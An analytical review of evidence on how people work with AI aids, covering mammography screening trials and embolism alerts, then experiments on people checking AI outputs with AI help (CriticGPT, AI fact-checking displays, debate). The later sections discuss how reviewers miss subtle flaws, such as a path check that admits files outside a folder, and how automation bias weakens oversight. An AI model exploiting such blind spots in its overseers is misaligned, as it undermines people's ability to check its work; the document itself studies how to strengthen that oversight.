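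Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology studied nearly a quarter of a million mammograms and found that a single radiologist with CAD was more sensitive than two without it and recalled fewer women, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008). Yee, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, presented the study as a rebuttal to Fenton. However, Lehman and colleagues class it among the studies that used past results as the comparison, so much the same doubts about changes over time apply. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, expected CAD to become more important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems.

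Lehman and colleagues estimated that by 2015 CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. Fenton responded to their results with a commentary calling on Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to stop paying for CAD (The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015)). The observational evidence supports ending coverage better than it supports the claim that CAD causes missed cancers, because an insurer can reasonably ask for proof of benefit and there was little after 17 years.

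### An alert after a normal reading

The best observational evidence on current AI comes from Germany, where two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara, a Berlin company whose staff took part in the research, supplied the software.

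The software combined two display orders. It labelled the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, so radiologists saw the label before they opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist called such an examination normal, an alert outlined the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this alert the safety net. It follows the second-read order, but appears only when a radiologist gives a normal reading to one of the examinations the software rated most suspicious. The remaining examinations had no label or alert.

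In the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 women. Radiologists changed their answer for 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, a far better ratio than for the marks described at the start. The result also suggests that radiologists will revise a first answer if alerts are rare. They accepted 48% of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists accepted only about a tenth of the flags they had disagreed with.

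Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably true of most but not all, since the other radiologist may have flagged some. Radiologists who rely on the alert may also search less carefully in the first reading and miss cancers they would otherwise have found. The number of cancers among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected is also unknown, but follow-up over two to three years should show it.

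### How the worklist distorted the comparison

Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in Vara's viewer. During the study, the researchers learned that this choice often depended on the "normal" label. Some radiologists worked through a tab in Vara's viewer that listed only the examinations with that label, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because suspicious cases go to a consensus conference, which is easier to run if everyone has marked the images in the same viewer, and because for part of the study Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together.

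This left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group. The software had assessed those women's examinations too, without showing radiologists the results, so examinations with the same label can be roughly compared between the groups. The rates by label below are calculated from Eisemann and colleagues' counts.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
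| Labelled "normal" by the AI | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Among those labelled "normal" | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Among the rest | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Cancers per 1,000 after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

If the AI had made no difference, this sorting would still have given the AI group about 13% fewer cancers per 1,000 women than the control group.

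The researchers therefore dropped their planned analysis and used simulated data to look for a method that could correct the bias. The one they chose first estimates the probability *e* that a particular team of readers would use Vara's viewer for an examination with a particular label. Each examination in the AI group gets a weight of 1 − *e*, and each one in the control group gets a weight of *e*. If a team reads 100 "normal" examinations and uses the viewer for 90 of them, those 90 get a weight of 0.1 each and the other ten get 0.9 each, so the weights in each group add up to nine. Most of the weight goes to teams that used both viewers often.

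After this adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected per 1,000 women (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and 2.5% fewer recalls, though the difference in recalls could be due to chance. The finding on cancers looks fairly solid because the AI group had the higher detection rate both before and after adjustment. The finding on recalls depends entirely on the adjustment, since the raw recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group.

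Some bias may remain. Among the examinations without a "normal" label, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may still have included slightly more cancer. Differences between teams could explain this, and the analysis adjusts for those. Bias could also run in the other direction if radiologists opened an examination in Vara's viewer, noticed something suspicious and moved to the other viewer to report it. A check with a sham intervention in place of the AI gave a difference of only 0.8%, but with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%.

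The "normal" label raises the same worry as an unmarked image, that radiologists will read less carefully. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with this label, compared with the 36 expected at the control group's rate. The shortfall could be due to chance or to the way radiologists chose their viewer, but it would also be expected if the label made them less careful. It is small compared with the 204 cancers found as a result of alerts. Radiologists read examinations labelled "normal" in a median of 16 seconds and unlabelled ones in 30. The study did not time readings without AI, so part of that difference may be because the images were easier.

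Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations labelled "normal". Radiologists would read 57% fewer examinations, detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they do now.

Nishikawa's argument about CAD also applies here, though this time it weakens the case for the software. Sites that have just introduced an aid find cancers missed in earlier rounds, so part of the gain of one cancer per 1,000 women may fade. DCIS also accounts for 0.6 per 1,000 of that gain. The benefit to women will depend on whether fewer cancers appear between screenings and whether later rounds find fewer advanced cancers.

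### Growing agreement with the AI

Studies of routine use can also show how radiologists' reliance on an aid changes over months or years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 chest scans read by 389 radiologists at one American health system. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. From 2019, the health system's eight sites introduced an AI program that moved scans with a possible clot to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. The alert usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so in practice the program was mostly a concurrent aid.

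In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans in which the AI found none.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned which alerts to believe, or that they stopped checking them. Suppose the AI reports 1,000 clots in each year and 900 of them are real. These invented figures show how both explanations can produce the same rejection rates:

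| | Real clots accepted, of 900 | False alerts accepted, of 100 | Alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 690 | 10 | 30% |
| Second year, after learning | 870 | 10 | 12% |
| Second year, with automation bias | 790 | 90 | 12% |

To tell whether radiologists learned to judge the alerts or just came to trust them more, researchers need to know which alerts were right. A panel could reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the correct alerts and no more of the false ones. The panel should also read some scans without an alert, because growing trust could lead radiologists to miss clots that the AI had missed. The steady 2% to 3% is mildly reassuring on this point, but it does not show how many clots both the AI and the radiologists missed.

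Hiding the AI's output on a random share of scans would let researchers test, as the panel can't, whether radiologists come to agree more with the AI even when they can't see its answer. If they did, their own reading must have improved, or the cases must have become easier. Researchers would have to follow the same radiologists over time with the same version of the software. At this health system, the mix of radiologists changed, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI to 75% with it.

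The existing records provide only weak evidence. If radiologists accept 18 percentage points more of the alerts, and the AI flags about 11% of scans, they should diagnose about two more clots per 100 scans. The diagnosis rate stayed near 10%, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, enough to hide such a rise. Death rates were also roughly unchanged, but they are a poor measure of a few extra errors in either direction.

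Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. Among those whose first scan had an AI alert that the radiologist rejected, the AI and the radiologist agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Those percentages could come from as few as 26 patients, all of whom had some reason to be scanned again. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans, so the second result does not show who was right about the first.

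Not all radiologists came to trust the AI more. Those who disagreed with it most rejected about 65% of its alerts at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some may have deferred too much and then returned to their own judgment. But half of the radiologists read fewer than six scans a month, which would bring them about seven alerts a year, so the extremes partly reflect small numbers. Acceptance also varied with how closely radiologists looked at the alerts. Those who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of all alerts, while those who did so for 8% or 45% accepted 81%. Radiologists may therefore accept fewer alerts because they ignore them or because they examine them closely.

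### Habit and the loss of unaided skill

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer a way to measure such changes. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that they reviewed, only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes with exposure. They propose comparing four kinds of decision-maker at the same moment. Suppose that, a year into a trial, the share of correct decisions is as follows (the numbers are invented):

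| History | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Has the AI for the first time today | 86% |
| Has had the AI all year | 83% |
| Had the AI until yesterday, but not today | 77% |

The *immediate effect* of the AI is then 86 − 80, or six points. The *habituation effect*, the change due to a year of use, is 83 − 86, or minus three. The two add up to the total effect of three points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it. Here it is 77 − 80, or minus three, which would be a loss of unaided skill.

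An ordinary trial, with one group that always has the AI and one that never does, would measure only the gain of three points. Wang and Baiocchi therefore add groups that start using the AI at different times and groups that stop at different times. This design needs more participants than a simple trial to measure the total effect equally well. The software must also stay the same throughout, which rules out a study like PRAIM, where Vara updated its AI models three times. But the design avoids a flaw in trials that switch the AI on and off at random from case to case. In those trials, everyone soon has some experience of the AI, so their unaided decisions no longer show how they would perform if they had never used it.

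The best-known evidence for a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera and AI can mark polyps on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Wang and Baiocchi cite on this concern, compared examinations that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

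A fall of six points would be serious if AI had caused it, but the study could not show that because it had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, observed over the same period. A change in the patients, the workload or the staff could also have lowered the rate. Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors may have got used to it directing their attention and searched less thoroughly when it was off, rather than forgotten how to recognise a polyp. They could perhaps correct that habit more quickly than they could regain a lost skill.

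Either kind of decline would matter most in the second-read order and in independent double reading, which both depend on a good unaided search. In the second-read order, the decline would also be hard to notice, because a worse first reading would make the software seem more useful.

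## Prospective trials of AI in cancer screening

In a prospective trial, researchers decide in advance how radiologists will read each woman's mammogram, so radiologists can't choose when to use the AI, which they could do in the German PRAIM study. The main trials compare the workflows below with the usual practice of two human readers without AI.

| Trial and workflow | What the AI does | What the readers see, and when |
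|---|---|---|
| CADET II (Britain), one reader plus CAD | Marks suspicious places | One reader searches the images, then looks at the marks |
| MASAI (Sweden), AI first | Scores every examination and marks suspicious places | One reader for most examinations, two for those with high scores, with AI support during the reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden), AI as an extra reader | Judges every examination independently | Two readers see nothing from the AI, but a consensus panel sees its answer |
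| EDITH (UK), AI as second reader | Checks every examination after one human reader | The reader answers first, and disagreements go to arbitration |
| EDITH (UK), AI first | Rates the likelihood of cancer | One reader if the rating is low, two if it is high, all knowing the rating |

### One reader with CAD or two readers

CADET II, published in 2008, tested whether CAD could replace the second reader in British screening. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that the researchers randomly assigned women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Most of the 31,057 women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same images.

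Double reading found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women and single reading with CAD found 7.02. Of the 227 cancers that at least one workflow found, double reading missed 28 and single reading with CAD missed a different 29. Single reading with CAD also recalled more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that would mean 10,000 more recalls. The economic study concluded that CAD was unlikely to be a cost-effective replacement for the second reader.

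The trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. A single reader might have found nearly as many cancers without them. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) screened 1,049 abstracts for *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found only four studies that met their criteria, and judged the evidence insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two readers.

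The result may also depend on how well readers have learned to use CAD. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes an earlier British experiment in which readers practised for two months on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to dismissing marks. Few ordinary clinics are likely to offer that much training.

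### A score that decides how many people read

MASAI gave the AI a much larger role. Its software scored each examination in the AI group and sent those with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the workflow combined the AI-first order with marks available during the reading. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

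According to Sánchez, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The results for all 105,934 women, minus a few exclusions, are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

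| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

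With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (confidence interval 9% to 51%) while doing 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so false recalls hardly changed. This is a far better result than at seven American facilities using CAD, where recalls rose sharply but cancer detection did not.

About 30% of the additional cancers were in situ, but the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that detecting the additional cancers suggests a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but a cancer that would have stayed harmless for years would probably also be small and confined to the breast.

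### Cancers that appear between screenings

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Many interval cancers grow quickly. If a programme finds more cancers at screening but has just as many interval cancers as before, the additional cancers it finds may be mostly slow-growing.

MASAI's AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they did rule it out. This is good evidence that the programme could cut 44% of its readings without a large rise in interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced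 breast cancers* goes beyond this evidence by presenting the 12% reduction as established. It also reports fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes in the AI group (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group over the same period, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to develop cancer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group afterwards. The difference of 65 probably includes some cancers that the control group's next screening will find. It may also include some that would never have caused symptoms, and some of it may be chance.

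Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI-supported reading. If the only extra cancers it found had been the 11 that would otherwise have appeared between screenings, sensitivity would have been about 77%, so roughly half of the gain comes from cancers whose early detection may or may not help the woman. The next round of screening should show how many such cancers are found later in the control group.

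Even excellent AI could not prevent most interval cancers by reading mammograms. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 82 of the women. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers in southern Sweden. In 19% of the women, the AI gave its highest score and marked the right place, and radiologists could see at least faint signs there.

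If radiologists had recalled every woman in that 19%, interval cancers would have fallen by about a fifth. So a fall of 12% is about as much as anyone could reasonably have expected, but proving a fall that size at MASAI's rates would require about 590,000 women in each group.

### An AI that readers cannot see

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result until they had given their own. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists and the AI judged each mammogram independently, and any examination that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. All 55,581 women had all three readings. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the trial, then worked out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to consensus discussion.

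| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Two radiologists and the AI together found 19 more cancers than the two radiologists alone, and would have found only eight fewer with one radiologist removed. But no radiologist in the trial worked with the AI as the only other reader. A radiologist who knows that no other person will check the images might search more carefully, or might search less carefully because the AI is so good.

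The panel was much more sceptical of the AI than of radiologists. In a later analysis, Dembrower and colleagues found that the panel recalled about 5% of women flagged by the AI alone and 14% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Among the women recalled, 22% of the first group and 3% of the second had cancer. Flags from the AI alone therefore still led to more cancer diagnoses, about ten per 1,000 flags compared with about five per 1,000 from one radiologist alone.

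This looks like automation neglect at the consensus stage, but the percentages can't prove it, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a higher share of them. It would help to know how many of the women the panel sent home despite an AI flag later developed cancer. The panel also had good reason to be selective, since the AI alone had flagged well over 1,000 women.

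The arbitration panel's attitude to AI limits what retrospective studies of AI as a second reader can show about screening in practice. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes a study of 115,973 old British mammograms in which Google's AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54. Because the study had more than three years of follow-up, the researchers could credit the AI with cancers that the original readers had missed. In a working programme, though, an AI flag on such a cancer leads to a diagnosis only if the arbiters agree to recall the woman.

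Another option is to obtain new evidence instead of asking people to re-read the same images. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial in which an AI tool scored mammograms that radiologists had already called normal. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, and half of those who did had an MRI scan. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 16.5 in an earlier trial that chose women by breast density. The trial will also test whether finding these cancers early helps, with advanced cancer over 27 months as its main outcome.

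### The British trial of two AI workflows

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced the trial in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. Recruitment did not begin until November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. No results are available yet. Enrolment is expected to continue until late 2028, according to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025).

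EDITH compares two AI workflows with the usual double reading. In the first, the one press reports usually describe, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, AI rates each examination before anyone reads it. One person reads those with a low rating and two people read those with a high rating, and the readers know the rating as they read. Examinations with a very high rating always go to arbitration, even if both readers think they are normal. Each centre will use all three workflows, and a random draw determines which one applies on a given clinic day.

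The researchers will judge an AI workflow better at finding cancer if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target they took from MASAI. The workflow must lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screening, which should help show how many of the extra cancers would have been found later anyway.

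Each centre receives one AI program at random and uses it in both AI workflows. Comparing the two workflows would therefore hold software quality constant, which comparing MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD cannot do. The registered plan compares each workflow only with double reading. But with 220,000 women in each group and about eight cancers found per 1,000, a direct comparison would have a margin of error of roughly half a cancer per 1,000, or somewhat more after allowing for similarities between results from the same clinic day.

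Because each centre uses all three workflows, the trial also shares the drawback, described earlier, of trials that switch AI on and off. If working with AI made readers search less carefully on days without AI too, double reading would get worse and the AI workflows would look better than they are. Readers could form new habits even before the main trial, because each centre starts with a set-up phase in which two readers may consider the AI's result alongside their own opinion, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

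### Why the trials do not settle the display order

In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks while reading the mammograms and found 29% more cancers than standard double reading did. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists saw the AI's findings only at the consensus discussion, and two radiologists plus the AI found 8% more cancers than two radiologists alone. These results do not establish that showing the AI earlier works better, because the trials used different software, thresholds and radiologists, and MASAI's true gain could be as low as 9%.

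In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in several ways: radiologists had accurate software to help them, most examinations had one reader instead of two, and readers knew which cases the AI had rated high-risk. The trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. That could be because the AI's marks added 2 and losing the second reader subtracted 0.6, or because the marks added 1.4 and losing the second reader made no difference. The result also doesn't show whether radiologists would have found more cancers if the marks had appeared only after their own search.

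A programme can adopt MASAI's workflow without separating these effects, because the trial tested the workflow as a whole. But the programme needs to know whether its own conditions are similar to the trial's. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

Researchers could isolate the effect of display order by randomising only the point at which readers see the AI's output and keeping the software, the number of readers and the arbitration rules the same. EDITH's AI-first workflow would be convenient for this. Readers could see the rating and any marks immediately on half the clinic days, and only after recording an answer on the other half.

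### The case for sorting examinations first

Double reading gives every mammogram the same effort, although more than 99% show no cancer. Suppose an AI rates 9,000 of 10,000 women as low-risk, and that group contains six of the 60 cancers. If two readers would find four of the six and one reader would find two, the second reading finds two extra cancers for 9,000 readings. The median reading time in PRAIM for examinations labelled normal was 16 seconds, at which rate those 9,000 readings would take 40 hours. Spending that time on the other 1,000 women, 54 of whom have cancer, would add more than two minutes per woman. Even a modest improvement in detection in that group would find more than two extra cancers.

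The time saved is worthwhile but won't end the shortage of radiologists. If Britain did 4.2 million mammogram readings a year (two for each of 2.1 million women) and AI made 44% of them unnecessary, at half a minute to a minute each, it would free about 15,000 to 31,000 hours a year, equivalent to 10 to 20 full-time posts. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

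### Cancers that the AI ranks low

In an AI-first programme, women whose cancers the AI rates as low risk bear most of the risk. Only one reader examines their images, and that reader may be less careful after seeing the rating. MASAI's total of 82 interval cancers shows that any additional missed cancers did not outweigh the gains, but some women in the AI group may have received a normal result for a cancer that two readers would have found.

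Researchers could estimate this loss by running the same software on the control group's mammograms after the trial and comparing how many cancers each workflow found among women with low scores. This would avoid the selection problem that affected the same comparison in PRAIM.

Part of the loss may be avoidable. In the example above, a reader who did not know about the low rating might have found three of the six cancers instead of two. A programme could hide the rating until the first reader has answered and only then use it to decide whether a second person should read the case. The first reader would know that most examinations are low-risk but not which ones, and the programme would still save nearly all the second readings.

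Women in Britain attend screening every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow there than it did in MASAI, where the follow-up was about two years. Both trials keep a human reader for every mammogram, so neither tests the proposal to let AI decide some cases alone.

After a trial ends, a programme also has to notice if an update makes the AI worse at rating some type of cancer. It could send a random 5% of low-rated examinations to a second reader who does not know the rating. But if one in 1,500 women with low-rated examinations has cancer, a centre with 20,000 low-rated women a year would double-read 1,000 of them and probably find no cancer. Only a national audit would include enough cases. With 1.9 million low-rated women, the 5% sample would contain about 63 cancers among 95,000 examinations, enough to reveal a large decline in a year but not a small one.

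## Experiments in which people check AI models with AI help

When a screening reader recalls a woman, a biopsy can usually show whether the suspicion was right. People who judge an AI model's answers, code or actions often have no such test, and the output may be too long or too technical for them to check alone. Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. The model's code checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This looks right and works on ordinary files, but it also accepts files in a folder called /safedir_old, and a link inside /safedir can lead to a file outside it. A reviewer who doesn't know about these cases will approve the code.

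The task comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which a second AI model pointed out both weaknesses. Missing weaknesses like these can affect more than one program, because developers train models partly by rewarding answers human raters prefer. If raters approve insecure code, the model learns to write more of it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI can write code faster than people can review it. In its survey, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try AI review.

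### AI critics and their invented faults

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI developed CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that commented on code. They built on a 2022 project in which Saunders and colleagues had trained smaller models to write critiques, mainly of summaries. To get code with known faults, McAleese's team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

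Other contractors then reviewed the code, either alone or with CriticGPT's comments already filled in to edit, which is a form of the concurrent order. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT alone caught many more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

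Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than unaided contractors, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They deleted many of its comments, so their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unaided contractors. They seldom added comments of their own. Experienced radiologists similarly dismiss many false marks but find few of the cancers that software misses.

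Critic models also have a trade-off between misses and false alarms, because longer critiques identify more real bugs but also include more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length but did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only the answers it had criticised, and contractors may have accepted some weak critiques. Even so, in about three-quarters of cases, the critique did not persuade contractors that anything serious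 was wrong.

AI comments on code are now common in software development, but programmers don't act on most of them. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, a much smaller share than they adopted from human reviewers. These figures don't show whether programmers were neglecting good advice or sensibly skipping trivial advice.

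A critique can itself be too technical to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected scientists' opinions of AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist thought an AI's objection to a paper's code was correct but could not be certain, because they had not read all the code. Another checked an objection by asking Claude Code, a second AI.

### Evidence or a verdict

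The most detailed experiment on what to show an overseer comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), online workers judged whether single sentences from answers that Google's AI model Gemini had given to real users were factually accurate. A typical sentence described phosphorus and nitrogen as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences.

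The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those 280 and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is a version of the AI-first order. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

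They then tested nine kinds of help for workers judging the difficult sentences. Eight showed different parts of the AI's output, and the ninth was a debate. Each kind of help was given to a separate group of about 72 workers, and a tenth group had no help. The table gives the share of the 280 difficult sentences that individual workers judged correctly.

| What workers saw | All | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
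|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | – | – |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Only the version with search results and quotations was significantly better overall than no help. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused strong automation bias (Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance) when the AI was wrong. The AI's searching seems to have been more useful to these workers than its conclusions. Raw search results helped little, so choosing the right quotations was probably important.

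Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. Showing them therefore helps overall only if the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time. It was right on 88% of the whole set but only 61% of the difficult sentences. If the effects were the same on easier sentences, a developer who tested the displays on the whole set would choose to show the verdict, even though hiding it would be better for the difficult cases that people actually have to decide.

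The automation bias occurred even though the display warned workers in several places that the information could be misleading. In another round, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of workers who got at least 80% right. Unaided workers then got 67% of the sentences the AI had got wrong right, compared with 61% without the bonus, so they had apparently tried harder. But workers who saw the verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided workers offered the same bonus.

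### Two AIs arguing

In the debate version, workers saw two complete outputs from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This removed the automation bias, but it also removed the benefit when the AI's own verdict was right. Workers may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

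According to Jain and colleagues' summary, earlier experiments found that debate helps human judges when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In some, the questions were about a story that only the debaters could read. When the judge had the same information, debate helped little, and further rounds of argument added nothing. This fits the result for quotations, where people also benefited from facts they didn't already have.

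### When practice changes the result

To see how well the best version could do, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from workers who saw the quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this round was open to everyone from the earlier rounds, so these workers had more practice than the ones whose ratings produced the 89.3% figure.

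Unaided workers improved with practice, judging 82.7% of all sentences correctly in a later round, up from 75.1%. In that round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced it. Part of the apparent two-point gain from AI help may therefore have come from practice.

The workers came from a shared pool in which some people had used the assistant before, so the experiment can't separate skill at checking facts from habits formed with the AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that could separate the two, in which some people start or stop using the AI partway through.

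### Fewer corrections where they matter

An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful by catching some of its mistakes, but this is hard in practice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. People add more when they are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI does only part of the work.

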